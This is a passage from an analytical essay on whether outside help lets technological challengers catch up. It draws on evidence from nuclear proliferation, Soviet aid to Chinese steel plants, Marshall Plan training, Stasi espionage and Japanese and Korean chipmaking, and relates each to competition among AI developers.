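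This kind of model multiplies separate effects. If a country with neither help nor industry has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a bomb each year, then over 20 years help alone would give it a 1.6% chance, industry alone 6%, and both together 40%. This resembles the theory of absorptive capacity, but Kroenig's formula assumes that the effects multiply. He doesn't test whether help did more for industrial countries, and he could hardly have done so with only three successful recipients.

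### Few cases, chosen recipients and missing spies

Kroenig's result remains statistically significant when he removes China, Israel or Pakistan individually, but not when he removes any two of them. As he points out, that is unsurprising, because only one successful recipient is then left. Although the finding draws on 5,901 country-years, it therefore depends on three countries, and a reader who doubts that help was decisive in two of them has little reason to trust the average effect.

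Suppliers also chose their recipients, and the countries they helped differed from the rest from the start. The country was above the industrial threshold in 75% of country-years with help and 23% of those without, and it had a lasting rival in 76% and 27%. Kroenig adjusts for this by matching each country-year with help to the most similar one without and discarding the rest. After matching, the figures are 75% and 73% for industry, and 77% and 74% for rivalry. The estimated effect of help rises to a factor of 12.8, but the range around it becomes very wide because only 280 observations remain.

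Matching corrects for the differences Kroenig measured, but not for how badly a government wanted the bomb, how good its physicists were or how much progress it had already made in secret. For example, two countries may both have a lasting rival while only one of them fears destruction.

In a companion study, *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position best explains who gets help. This suggests that suppliers weren't simply picking the countries most likely to succeed. But one condition he identifies is that supplier and recipient share an enemy, and countries with dangerous enemies have the strongest reasons to keep pursuing a bomb. The selection effect may therefore come more from recipients' motivation than from their ability.

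Kroenig's coding also leaves out much foreign help. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, where British scientists also worked. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. If these three countries count as assisted, six of the nine nuclear powers had outside help, and backing looks far more important.

That recount would be unfair unless it also included failures, and many countries received reactors without building a bomb. When Kroenig added help with reactors to his models, its estimated effect was negative in every one and statistically significant in some. A fair count of espionage would likewise have to include spying for programmes that failed, and few records of it exist. Changing the definition of help can therefore change the answer a lot in either direction.

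### Centrifuges built without a supplier

The strongest evidence that countries can manage without a backer comes from the history of the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp surveyed about twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s machine without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials.

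Accounts of his count differ slightly, but in both about two thirds of the countries succeeded largely alone. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 21 programmes, in which 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources.

The teams developing centrifuges were small. Australia's started with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp comparing such efforts with the wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which had 12,000 staff and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that fitted in a school cafeteria and made enough uranium for one bomb a year.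 In 2014, Kemp put the cost at as little as $20 million.

These countries had no supplier, but they had outside knowledge. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a simple and effective design in a 1960 report for the American government, and copies spread abroad. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, recalled getting his copy from an Italian on the original mailing list. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012) links the wide spread of the technology to the era's enthusiasm for civil nuclear trade. The countries in Kemp's survey resemble an AI developer that learns from a rival's published paper, because such a developer needs people who can understand the paper but does not need a backer.

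Kemp's evidence concerns enrichment, and most of the countries he studied went no further. MIT News' interview with Kemp, *3 Questions*, mentions Italy and Sweden as examples. His findings are therefore compatible with Kroenig's. Industrial countries could manage alone, and Kemp thinks the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Kroenig's estimate is an average over 1945 to 2000, so it may overstate the value of help to a capable country that started later.

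Kemp did find one remaining barrier, which is that a state must know how to run a research programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back. Restrictions on technology made those weaknesses worse. Foreign supplies may therefore matter most to badly run programmes, which are also the least able to use them.

### Help that slowed programmes down

Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that outside help can even delay a recipient. The argument concerns A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

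Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. The design joined several spinning tubes with flexible connectors, which made it much harder to build than a single-tube machine. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge and took six years to finish Khan's design, while home-grown programmes that built the simple type took two years on average.

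Iran and Libya received the same difficult centrifuge but lacked the workforce to master it. Because all the recipients used similar parts, Western intelligence agencies could follow the shipments. In 2003 American and British agencies tracked a cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it to Libya stopped, and Libya gave up its programme. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and learned to make the parts itself, but its first test in 2006 used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

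Comparing six years with two somewhat understates the value of imported help, because Pakistan's machine was more powerful than the simple ones and many of the countries that needed only two years had stronger industries. China also gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a weapon design, which probably saved it years. Montgomery's argument is strongest when a supplier hands over hardware or plans without people who understand them, and weakest when the supplier's engineers stay until the plant works.

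Brazil had a similar experience with a lawful supplier. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell it a complete nuclear industry, including an experimental enrichment process that forced uranium gas through curved nozzles. Brazil bought the process as a shortcut, but it never became economical. Brazil eventually enriched uranium with centrifuges from its own secret programme, which began with 10 to 20 people and which the government announced in 1987. It did gain some trained staff and infrastructure from the German deal.

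Foreign help can also change what the recipient's scientists want, as it did in Yugoslavia. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, criticises what he calls the "give-get" model, which assumes that recipients get whatever suppliers give. The United States, the Soviet Union and several European states helped Yugoslavia generously in the 1950s and 1960s, with few safeguards against military use.

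Foreign contacts gave Yugoslav scientists careers outside the control of the country's leader, Tito. Hymans, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that this made them less likely to stay loyal and more likely to object or leave. Their choices hastened the programme's collapse. The case doesn't contradict Kroenig's result for sensitive help, because it covers one country and most of the help was civil. For AI, the parallel is a backer that trains a challenger's best researchers and then hires them.

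Management may explain the success of weapons programmes better than supplies do. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before about 1970, and all seven succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Technology can't explain the slowdown, because the machinery had become cheaper and easier to build by then. Hymans blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and used appointments to reward loyalty. Stronger international pressure after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is another plausible cause, and his count can't separate the two.

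### Civil help and the wish for a bomb

Other researchers have counted civil nuclear help, which reached far more countries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civil cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to get the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann expanded the argument in his book *Atomic Assistance* and, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, applied it to early American help to Iran.

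In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined technical projects run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. They found that countries whose projects concerned producing and handling nuclear fuel were more likely to engage in weapons programmes.

These studies explain who seeks the bomb better than they explain who succeeds. Civil nuclear help trains people and makes a weapons programme look feasible, so a frightened government may decide to begin one. Kroenig's comparison leaves out this effect because it covers only existing programmes. In AI, the equivalent would be a company or country deciding to try to build a leading model because it could get chips cheaply. That would produce more challengers, with no guarantee that any of them caught up.

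The evidence on success is more mixed. Philipp Bleek's hazard models support neither Kroenig's finding nor Fuhrmann's, according to Hymans, and in some of them civil help is associated with a lower chance of getting the bomb. Bleek suspected that a missing variable explained this, but Kroenig's own result for reactors is in the same direction.

One explanation is political. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that energy programmes add to a country's technical ability but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. *Supply to Deny* likewise argues that nuclear supply has helped to limit the spread of weapons. A backer that can threaten to withdraw its help gains some control over how the recipient uses it.

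### How fissile material differs from AI

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has a fixed target. For planning purposes, the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a basic device, and a rival's progress doesn't raise those amounts. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov, says centrifuges spread partly because the necessary technology stayed the same while countries' own abilities grew. In AI, the level needed to lead keeps rising. The nuclear statistics are therefore evidence about whether help gets a challenger to a given level, but almost no evidence about whether it puts anyone in the lead.

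Reaching a fixed level of AI capability is easier for latecomers than building a nuclear weapon was. Each country must produce or obtain its own uranium, but anyone with enough hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model. The closest nuclear equivalent would be receiving a finished weapon. Improving on the copy still takes know-how, which was the obstacle for the slow recipients of Khan's designs.

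The nuclear data also group countries that couldn't build a bomb with countries that didn't want one. Japan counts as one of the nine recipients without a bomb, although it had the industry to build one and chose not to. Including such countries makes foreign help look less effective than it would among countries that were all trying. Most companies that raise billions of dollars to train AI models are trying to reach the frontier, so their failures are easier to interpret, although some aim for cheaper models instead.

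Foreign help with nuclear weapons also lasts longer than foreign help with AI. The reactor and reprocessing plant that France built at Dimona could keep producing plutonium for decades after the French engineers left. One large transfer of this kind could make a country a nuclear power, but an AI challenger needs a steady supply of chips to keep up.

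## Studies that separate a backer's effect from its choice of recipient

Kroenig's nuclear statistics can't rule out that foreign suppliers mostly dealt with countries that were determined to succeed anyway. If backers gave out help by lottery, the countries that got it would differ from the rest only by luck. Backers rarely do that, but accidents sometimes have a similar effect, as when a supplier quarrels with its client halfway through a programme or a budget shrinks after the applications are in. Economists call these natural experiments, and use them to compare organisations that got help with similar ones that just missed it.

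### Steel plants that lost their backer halfway

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build a set of huge industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects although the two governments approved only 139. Their total value equalled 45.7% of China's 1949 GDP. The Soviet Union gave no grants, lent a tenth of what China requested and charged world prices for machinery. China mainly gained access to the best Soviet equipment and to people who could teach its use.

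Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, studied the 304 steel plants in the programme. Each was supposed to receive machinery and blueprints, then about three years of training from Soviet experts. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production methods. They also taught supervisors quality control and technicians how to run the new machines.

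Soviet help to China ran late because Soviet factories lacked the capacity to fill the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the way. Some of the machinery was so new that the Soviet experts had to learn it themselves, and their translators took longer than planned to learn Chinese. The Chinese plants started up with old domestic equipment while they waited. The alliance then broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union stopped deliveries and recalled its experts, including those working on China's nuclear programme. By then 98 steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received nothing.

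Three of the plants show how arbitrary the outcome was. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The training team reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. When Gardner Clark, a scholar of the steel industry, visited in the early 1960s, he found Baotou making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. He found Tangshan's workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping enormous amounts of output, and Taiyuan running on equipment typical of the 1930s.

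### What training added to machines

Giorcelli and Li followed the plants through annual industry reports from 1949 to 2000. In simplified form, they estimated

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + δ × training

where "machines" is 1 for a plant that received Soviet equipment and 0 otherwise, and "training" is 1 for a plant that also received Soviet instruction. The plant effect absorbs permanent differences between plants, and the year effect absorbs shocks that hit all of them at once. That leaves β as the advantage of machines over no help, and δ as the further advantage of training. Giorcelli and Li estimated both separately for each year, from five years before the transfer to 40 years after it.

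For the first two years, plants that received only new machines produced no more than plants that received no help, probably because their workers couldn't operate the machines properly. The machine-only plants' advantage grew to 12.0% by the seventh year, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. In an earlier summary of the research, Giorcelli and Li put the working life of the Soviet machines at about 20 years, so the benefit lasted roughly as long as the machines.

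Trained plants were 7.9% ahead of the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% ahead after 20 and 48.7% ahead after 40. They used similar numbers of workers and amounts of coke and iron, so the training let them get more from the same inputs. The extra growth averaged only about 1% a year over the 40 years, so a five-year evaluation would have missed most of the gain.

The estimates for crude steel, which Giorcelli and Li treat as the plants' best product, show the two kinds of help trading places:

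| Years after the transfer | Gain from machines, compared with no help | Further gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% (not significant) | 0.4% (not significant) |
| 5 | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 8.5% (weakly significant) | 19.5% |
| 20 | 2.1% (not significant) | 23.2% |

Some of the gain came from better routines. Soviet experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so operators could correct a batch while making it. They also taught engineers to service machines before they broke down. Trained plants scrapped less steel, and their customers rejected less of it.

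Routines alone probably don't explain why the trained plants' lead was still widening after 40 years. These plants replaced their Soviet equipment, which was obsolete by the late 1960s. In the 1960s they developed their own version of the basic oxygen process, which turns iron into steel by blowing oxygen through the molten metal. They later adopted continuous casting, which shapes steel without first pouring it into separate moulds. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to adopt either technique than plants that had received nothing.

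Soviet experts had encouraged the plants to set up research laboratories, and trained plants ran their own schools for technicians. These schools mattered most during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when China suspended most advanced education. The training raised a plant's absorptive capacity, the share of outside knowledge it could use. This helped again after China opened to trade in 1978. Compared with machines-only plants, trained plants then bought 17.2% less foreign equipment to replace their own and 20.4% more to complement it. They also exported 33.9% more steel to Western countries.

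The benefits also spread to other factories. Those that supplied or bought from trained plants produced about 20% more than those linked to machines-only plants.

### How far to trust the steel result

The comparison is fair only if chance determined which plants received help before the split, and several checks support this. In the year before the planned transfer, average output in the three groups differed by less than half a percent, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. Their average scheduled delivery dates were also within a few months of each other. China could not easily have directed help to its best plants, because each plant was a copy of a particular Soviet one, and the experts and translators had prepared for specific machines.

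Giorcelli and Li also found no sign that the trained plants later had extra state loans, better political connections or less exposure to the famine of 1959 to 1961. Excluding Manchuria, where Japan had built an industrial base before 1945, barely changed the results. Firms from the programme's other industries showed the same pattern. Between 1998 and 2013, firms that had received training had 52.0% higher value added than firms that had received only machines. The firms with only machines did no better than those with no help.

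One remaining doubt is that well-run plants may have been ready for their experts sooner, although the documented delays were on the Soviet side. No plant received training without machines, so the study can't show what training alone would have achieved. Managers in the planned economy also had reasons to exaggerate their output figures, though other plants received the steel and could check the quantities.

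The paper's estimate that the 156 Projects returned about two and a half times their cost is less convincing. It counts everything the projects produced as a benefit, as if China would otherwise have put the money to no productive use in industry. Stephan Heblich and colleagues, whose research Giorcelli and Li discuss, found that counties hosting the projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost that advantage by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly and innovated less. Trained plants could still have outperformed untrained ones while the regions around both declined.

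The setting also limits what the result implies for AI. From 1960 to 1978 China was largely cut off from foreign technology, so a plant that missed its Soviet training had few ways to make up for it. An AI developer with plenty of chips but inexperienced staff can read published research or hire someone who has run a large training job. The gap between trained and untrained recipients should therefore close faster in AI than it did in Chinese steel. On the other hand, all 304 plants were still open and state-owned in 2000, whereas in a competitive industry a poorly trained recipient might have gone bankrupt long before its machines wore out.

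### Italian firms and a budget cut

Under the Marshall Plan, which paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after the Second World War, the United States brought Italian managers to American factories to learn how they were run, and gave Italian firms cheap loans to buy American machines. A firm could apply for the training, the loans or both.

Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions applied for US help with management or technology. In 1952, after officials had reviewed the applications, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget and kept the program in only one province per region. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) compared firms in those provinces with firms elsewhere that had applied for the same help. Restricting the comparison to applicants matters because firms that never applied were smaller and less productive on average.

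Giorcelli's data cover all 6,065 eligible firms, from five years before the programme to 15 years after it. Ninety percent of the firms that sent managers to America survived for 15 years, compared with 68% of those that lost their place. Productivity at the participating firms rose 15% within a year and 49.3% over 15 years, and was still increasing at the end. Within three years, more than 90% of them had adopted American practices such as regular maintenance and order tracking, and they were still using them 15 years later.

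The difference in survival makes the productivity estimate harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the comparison firms had closed by the end. If the weakest closed first, the survivors were better than average, and the true effect of training is larger than the estimate. In a 2016 draft, Giorcelli calculated upper and lower bounds to allow for this. They were wide but confirmed the pattern.

The machines had a shorter effect. Productivity rose gradually for ten years and then levelled off. The 2016 draft reports gains of 8.7% after five years and 19.8% after ten. In Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms’ performance in the long run*, Giorcelli concludes that firms with better machines were no better off in the long run than those outside the programme. But a gain that levels off still leaves a firm ahead, and the abstract of the published paper reports only that the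 improvement flattened out. The safer reading is that the benefit of equipment disappeared in Chinese steel but only stopped growing in Italy.

Firms that received both kinds of help gained more than the separate effects added together, and Giorcelli puts the extra productivity gain at 12.1% over 15 years. Kroenig assumed this interaction in his model of nuclear programmes but did not test it.

The firms that gained most from machines alone were already productive, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. The firms that gained most from training were larger and had started out less productive. A backer can therefore help a weak recipient if it supplies the skills the recipient lacks. This fits Kemp's view that poor management held back nuclear programmes such as Libya's, though Italian factory owners who applied for training were probably more willing to change than Libya's dictator.

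The new practices hardly spread to other firms. One reason may be that 88% of the managers who had visited America were still at the same firm 15 years later, so rivals had little chance to hire them.

### Knowledge taken without a willing backer

A country can also gain knowledge from a foreign organisation through espionage. This removes the backer's choice of recipient, because the owner of the knowledge never agreed to supply anyone. But the spies choose their targets, which creates a different selection problem.

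East Germany's state security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of 189,725 items that its informants abroad supplied between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the spying was worth. They sorted the items by keyword into 16 industrial sectors, then tested whether a larger inflow of items into a sector over three years led to a smaller productivity gap between West and East Germany in that sector over the next three. They measured productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain.

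A simple correlation could mislead if the Stasi sent its spies into sectors that were about to improve anyway. In one analysis, Glitz and Meyersson used only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, before anyone could know which sectors would do well later. In another, they looked at cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting, which cut the flow of information to a sector for reasons that probably had little to do with East German factories.

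In the 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson reported that both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in the inflow narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points. They also tested whether the stolen information predicted productivity gaps between West Germany and other developed countries. It didn't, as one would expect if only East Germany had the information.

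The 2020 paper concludes that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would have been without espionage, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 2017 version of the paper implies a much smaller one. It put West Germany's productivity advantage at 189% in 1989 and estimated that the advantage would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying, a change of only about 2% in the same ratio.

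Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and sectors closer to the West German technological frontier gained the most. The computer and electronics sector stayed far behind even though it was the Stasi's main target. By the 2017 estimates, West German electronics was 5.2 times as productive as East German electronics in 1989, and the ratio would have been 6.6 without the spying.

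Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson told *Science*, in an interview that OODA Loop quotes. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, goes further and argues that the spying was ultimately a failure, according to Georgia Tech. The two views are largely compatible, because stolen knowledge can raise productivity for years while weakening the research a country needs to get ahead.

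The closest parallel in AI to East German industrial espionage is distilling a model against its owner's wishes. The East German result suggests that distillation should help most when a developer is already near the frontier, and that a developer that relies on it may neglect its own research. The parallel is loose. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany had a planned economy under a trade embargo. Distillation also produces a working model, while a stolen blueprint is only a design that a factory must still turn into a product.

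### Grants and venture capital

Steel furnaces and factory visits have little in common with how most technology companies raise money. Two studies of American start-ups come closer, and each isolates the funder's effect in a different way.

Sabrina Howell's 2017 paper *Financing Innovation* examines research grants that the US Department of Energy gives to small companies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund them in order until the money runs out. The last winner and the first loser are probably about equally good, so a sharp difference in their later results probably comes from the grant. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

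A first grant of about $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and revenue. The effects were largest for companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere. A second grant of about $1 million had far weaker effects.

Howell also concluded that the first grant helped companies more by paying for a prototype that showed whether the technology worked than by telling investors that experts thought well of the company. Outside capital can therefore have a large effect when a lack of money is holding a company back and a small sum is enough to fix that. The design reveals little about companies far from the cut-off, such as an outstanding applicant that would have found money anyway. It also can't show whether the billions that an AI company raises have a similar effect, since by then investors have usually seen a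 working product.

Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) asks whether experienced venture capitalists make companies successful or choose ones that would succeed anyway. Companies whose investors have more experience go public more often. But the most experienced investors also get first pick of companies, and promising founders prefer them.

Sørensen modelled the market as a two-sided match, in which investors choose companies and companies choose investors, because he had no budget cut or ranked list to work with. In this model, which investor a company gets depends partly on which other companies are looking for funding. The same company might get a top investor in a year with few strong rivals and a lesser one in a year with many. Because the competition changes the match without changing the company, the model can separate the investor's influence from its choice of company.

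Sørensen found that experienced investors both helped companies go public and picked companies that were more likely to do so, but the picking mattered almost twice as much. If companies with experienced investors went public 9 percentage points more often, a little over 3 points would come from what the investors did and the rest from which companies they picked. Sørensen compared experienced investors with less experienced ones, so his estimate doesn't measure the value of having any investor at all. It also depends on his model of how investors and companies choose each other, which makes it less direct evidence than an accident like the Sino-Soviet split.

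### Whether lasting help can change who leads

Of the forms of support in these studies, training has the longest record, and it outlasted both the equipment and the relationship with the backer. But the studies compare recipients with similar organisations that received no support, and a challenger can easily outperform those organisations while remaining far behind the leader.

American experts reported in 1949 that Italian plants used 50% to 400% more workers than their output required. If that range reflects the productivity gap with American factories, a 49.3% gain would have just about closed it for the best Italian plants, but left American factories more than three times as productive as the worst. This comparison mixes two measures of productivity and assumes that American factories did not improve for 15 years, so if anything it overstates how much of the gap the programme closed.

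In 2022, six of the world's ten largest steel producers were Chinese, and five of those six belonged to clusters that had received Soviet training. But the Soviet experts had left more than 60 years earlier, and China's enormous demand for steel must explain much of these producers' size. The Soviet help seems to have had far more influence on which Chinese plants did well than on whether China would produce the most steel.

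AI equipment should lose its value much faster than steelmaking equipment did. The Soviet furnaces gave an advantage for more than a decade because steelmaking changed slowly, but leading AI developers soon outgrow any fixed stock of chips.

Specific skills will also become outdated quickly in AI, but the trained steel plants stayed ahead because they could adopt new methods. An AI developer that has learned to run large experiments and judge their results should keep that ability when techniques change. The bigger risk is losing the people who have it. The Italian firms kept nearly all their American-trained managers, while AI researchers often move between companies and can take what they learned to a competitor. Know-how may therefore outlast a backer's support only at AI developers that can keep their researchers.

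## Catching up in bombs, memory chips, computers and airliners

Unlike natural experiments, which compare recipients with their neighbours, the history of a single challenger can show how it went from far behind the leader to parity or failure.

A case history records the order of events, so a reader can check whether help arrived before the progress credited to it. It can also show which obstacle held the challenger back and whether the help removed it. It can't show what would have happened without the help. Historians also write far more about successes than failures, so counting famous cases would exaggerate how often help works. Comparing rivals from the same period that received different help partly makes up for these limits.

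### Soviet, British and Chinese bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. According to The New York Review of Books, many soldiers and politicians in the West thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union was too backward to build one for many years. One reason they were wrong is that Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth spy, named Seborer. Files that might reveal what he passed on were still secret.

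Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb programme are rough. David Holloway, a leading historian of the programme, believes stolen secrets cut months or even years off it, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, wrote at the time that the material let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

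A bomb also needs plutonium, and the Soviet Union had very little uranium from which to make it. In 1945 Soviet search teams in Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year in starting the first production reactor. The reactor began running in June 1948, but the programme didn't have enough plutonium for a test until the summer of 1949. If plutonium set the date, the stolen bomb design saved only the time Soviet designers would have needed to finish their own design after the plutonium was ready. Intelligence about American reactors probably sped up plutonium production too, so the two-year estimate isn't absurd, but the bomb design alone can't account for it.

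The Soviet physicists could also have designed a bomb themselves. In September 1951, two years after the first test, they tested a lighter device of their own with about twice the yield of the copy. The two-year gap fits the usual estimate, but by then they had also learned from building and exploding the American design.

Britain had helped start the American bomb project and sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In August 1946 the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who led the design, had worked at Los Alamos. The Americans had kept the British away from their plutonium plants during the war, so British engineers had to work out much of plutonium production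 for themselves.

Britain took five years and nine months from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order for a crash programme in August 1945. Spying may have saved the Soviets two years, so without it they might have taken six, very close to the British time. The comparison proves little, because Britain had its own veterans of the American project but far less money, while Stalin gave his programme first claim on all resources, including prison labour. But the British case shows that a country can lose its backer and still succeed if its people have already learned most of what they need.

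American help resumed in 1958, a year after Britain tested hydrogen bombs. Britain then received American warhead designs and built its weapons around them for decades. A table listing Britain as a nuclear power with a generous American backer would be accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking the backing made Britain a nuclear power, when Britain already was one before the help resumed.

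The Soviet Union itself backed China. In October 1957 it promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to make more. In June 1959 it told the Chinese government it would send neither, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its nuclear experts, along with those training China's steelworkers. China gave its weapon project the code name 596, after the year and month of the refusal. By then, Soviet engineers had supplied a research reactor and helped to design and equip a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

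Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant and had weapons-grade uranium by January 1964. China tested its first bomb that October, nine years and nine months after its leaders decided to build one and four years after the Soviet experts went home. Its senior physicists had trained abroad, Qian Sanqiang in Paris and Deng Jiaxian at Purdue University in Indiana. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later with no Soviet help. The United States took more than seven years to get from the first step to the second, although it didn't know in advance that a hydrogen bomb would work.

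Soviet help probably gave China the bomb several years sooner, because it included work on an enrichment plant, the slowest part of such a project. China would probably have built a bomb anyway, since its leaders had committed themselves before most of the help arrived and continued after it stopped, through a famine. Outside help also seems to have changed only the date of the Soviet bomb. None of the three countries took the lead, and the United States had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first.

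### Japan's joint chip programme

Memory chips are a harder test of catching up than bombs, because the chips kept improving. The capacity of DRAM, the standard chip for a computer's working memory, quadrupled about every three years. In the early 1970s Japanese companies lagged well behind American ones in chips storing four and then 16 kilobits, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. In 1975 a senior Japanese telephone engineer visited IBM and came back believing that IBM's next computers would use chips with a million bits.

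A year later, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and five computer makers set up a joint laboratory for chipmaking technology. The companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, and the programme ran until 1980. It cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to METI, MITI's successor. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988.

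How large the subsidy looks depends on whether it is compared with total sales or chip sales. METI puts government subsidies to the participants between 1973 and 1984 at no more than 0.3% to 0.5% of their sales. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, estimates that the programme added research money worth 3% to 4% of Japanese companies' chip sales in its early years. Both can be right, because the participants also sold televisions, generators and many other products. Sigurdson's figure better reflects how much the money mattered to the engineers who received it.

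Much of the help came from abroad. Between a quarter and a third of the programme's budget went on the most advanced American equipment. According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), MITI had earlier decided which Japanese companies could license foreign chip technology, and in 40% of cases it forced changes to the agreement in their favour. Japan's government therefore backed its companies and also got them better terms from other backers.

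Sigurdson reports that some company insiders doubt the joint programme mattered much. They say that researchers in the laboratory had little support from their companies' business departments, and that the programme neglected processors and software and mainly benefited Japanese makers of chip equipment. The planners also expected that drawing finer circuits would soon require electron beams, but optical methods kept improving, and electron beams were not needed as soon as they had expected.

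Sigurdson gives the programme considerable credit, but he also names advantages that didn't come from the state. Japanese manufacturers controlled quality well, so a high proportion of their chips worked, and they paid for new factories out of profits from other products. These advantages seem to explain the size of Japan's success better than four years of joint research does. The programme's most likely contribution was getting five cautious rivals to invest in the next generation of equipment at the same time, a few years sooner than they otherwise would have.

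Sigurdson estimates that Japan's lead lasted from about 1984 to 1990. At one point in the 1980s, Japanese companies met about 90% of world demand for 256-kilobit memory chips, and Intel and other American companies left the DRAM business. The United States and European governments then backed research consortia of their own. American companies recovered in processors, where design mattered more than factory skill. Buyers wary of depending on Japan turned to Korea and Taiwan.

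### Samsung's route into memory chips

In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, the founder of the Korean conglomerate Samsung, decided to make memory chips on a large scale. Korea's chip industry mostly assembled parts made elsewhere. Printing circuits on silicon wafers accounted for only 4.3% of its output, according to *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry* (Kim, 1996).

Samsung bought designs for 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit DRAMs from the American company Micron and licensed other memory technology from the Japanese company Sharp. It opened a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, where it could hire engineers it couldn't find in Korea. The subsidiary's results went to a team in Korea that worked on getting more good chips from each wafer. Samsung had a working 64-kilobit chip by the end of 1983. The Asia Business Daily estimates that this cut its lag behind American and Japanese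 producers from more than ten years to about four.

The licences didn't make the business profitable. By the end of 1984 Samsung had put 247.5 billion won, about $300 million, into its two chip sites, according to the Korean industry analyst 주 (2019). The price of a 64-kilobit chip then fell from about $3 to 30 cents in a year. Samsung's chip business had lost about 200 billion won by the end of 1986, yet the company kept building factories and developing the next generation of chips. In 1984 and 1985 it invested three times its chip revenue, and its electronics and telecommunications businesses covered the difference.

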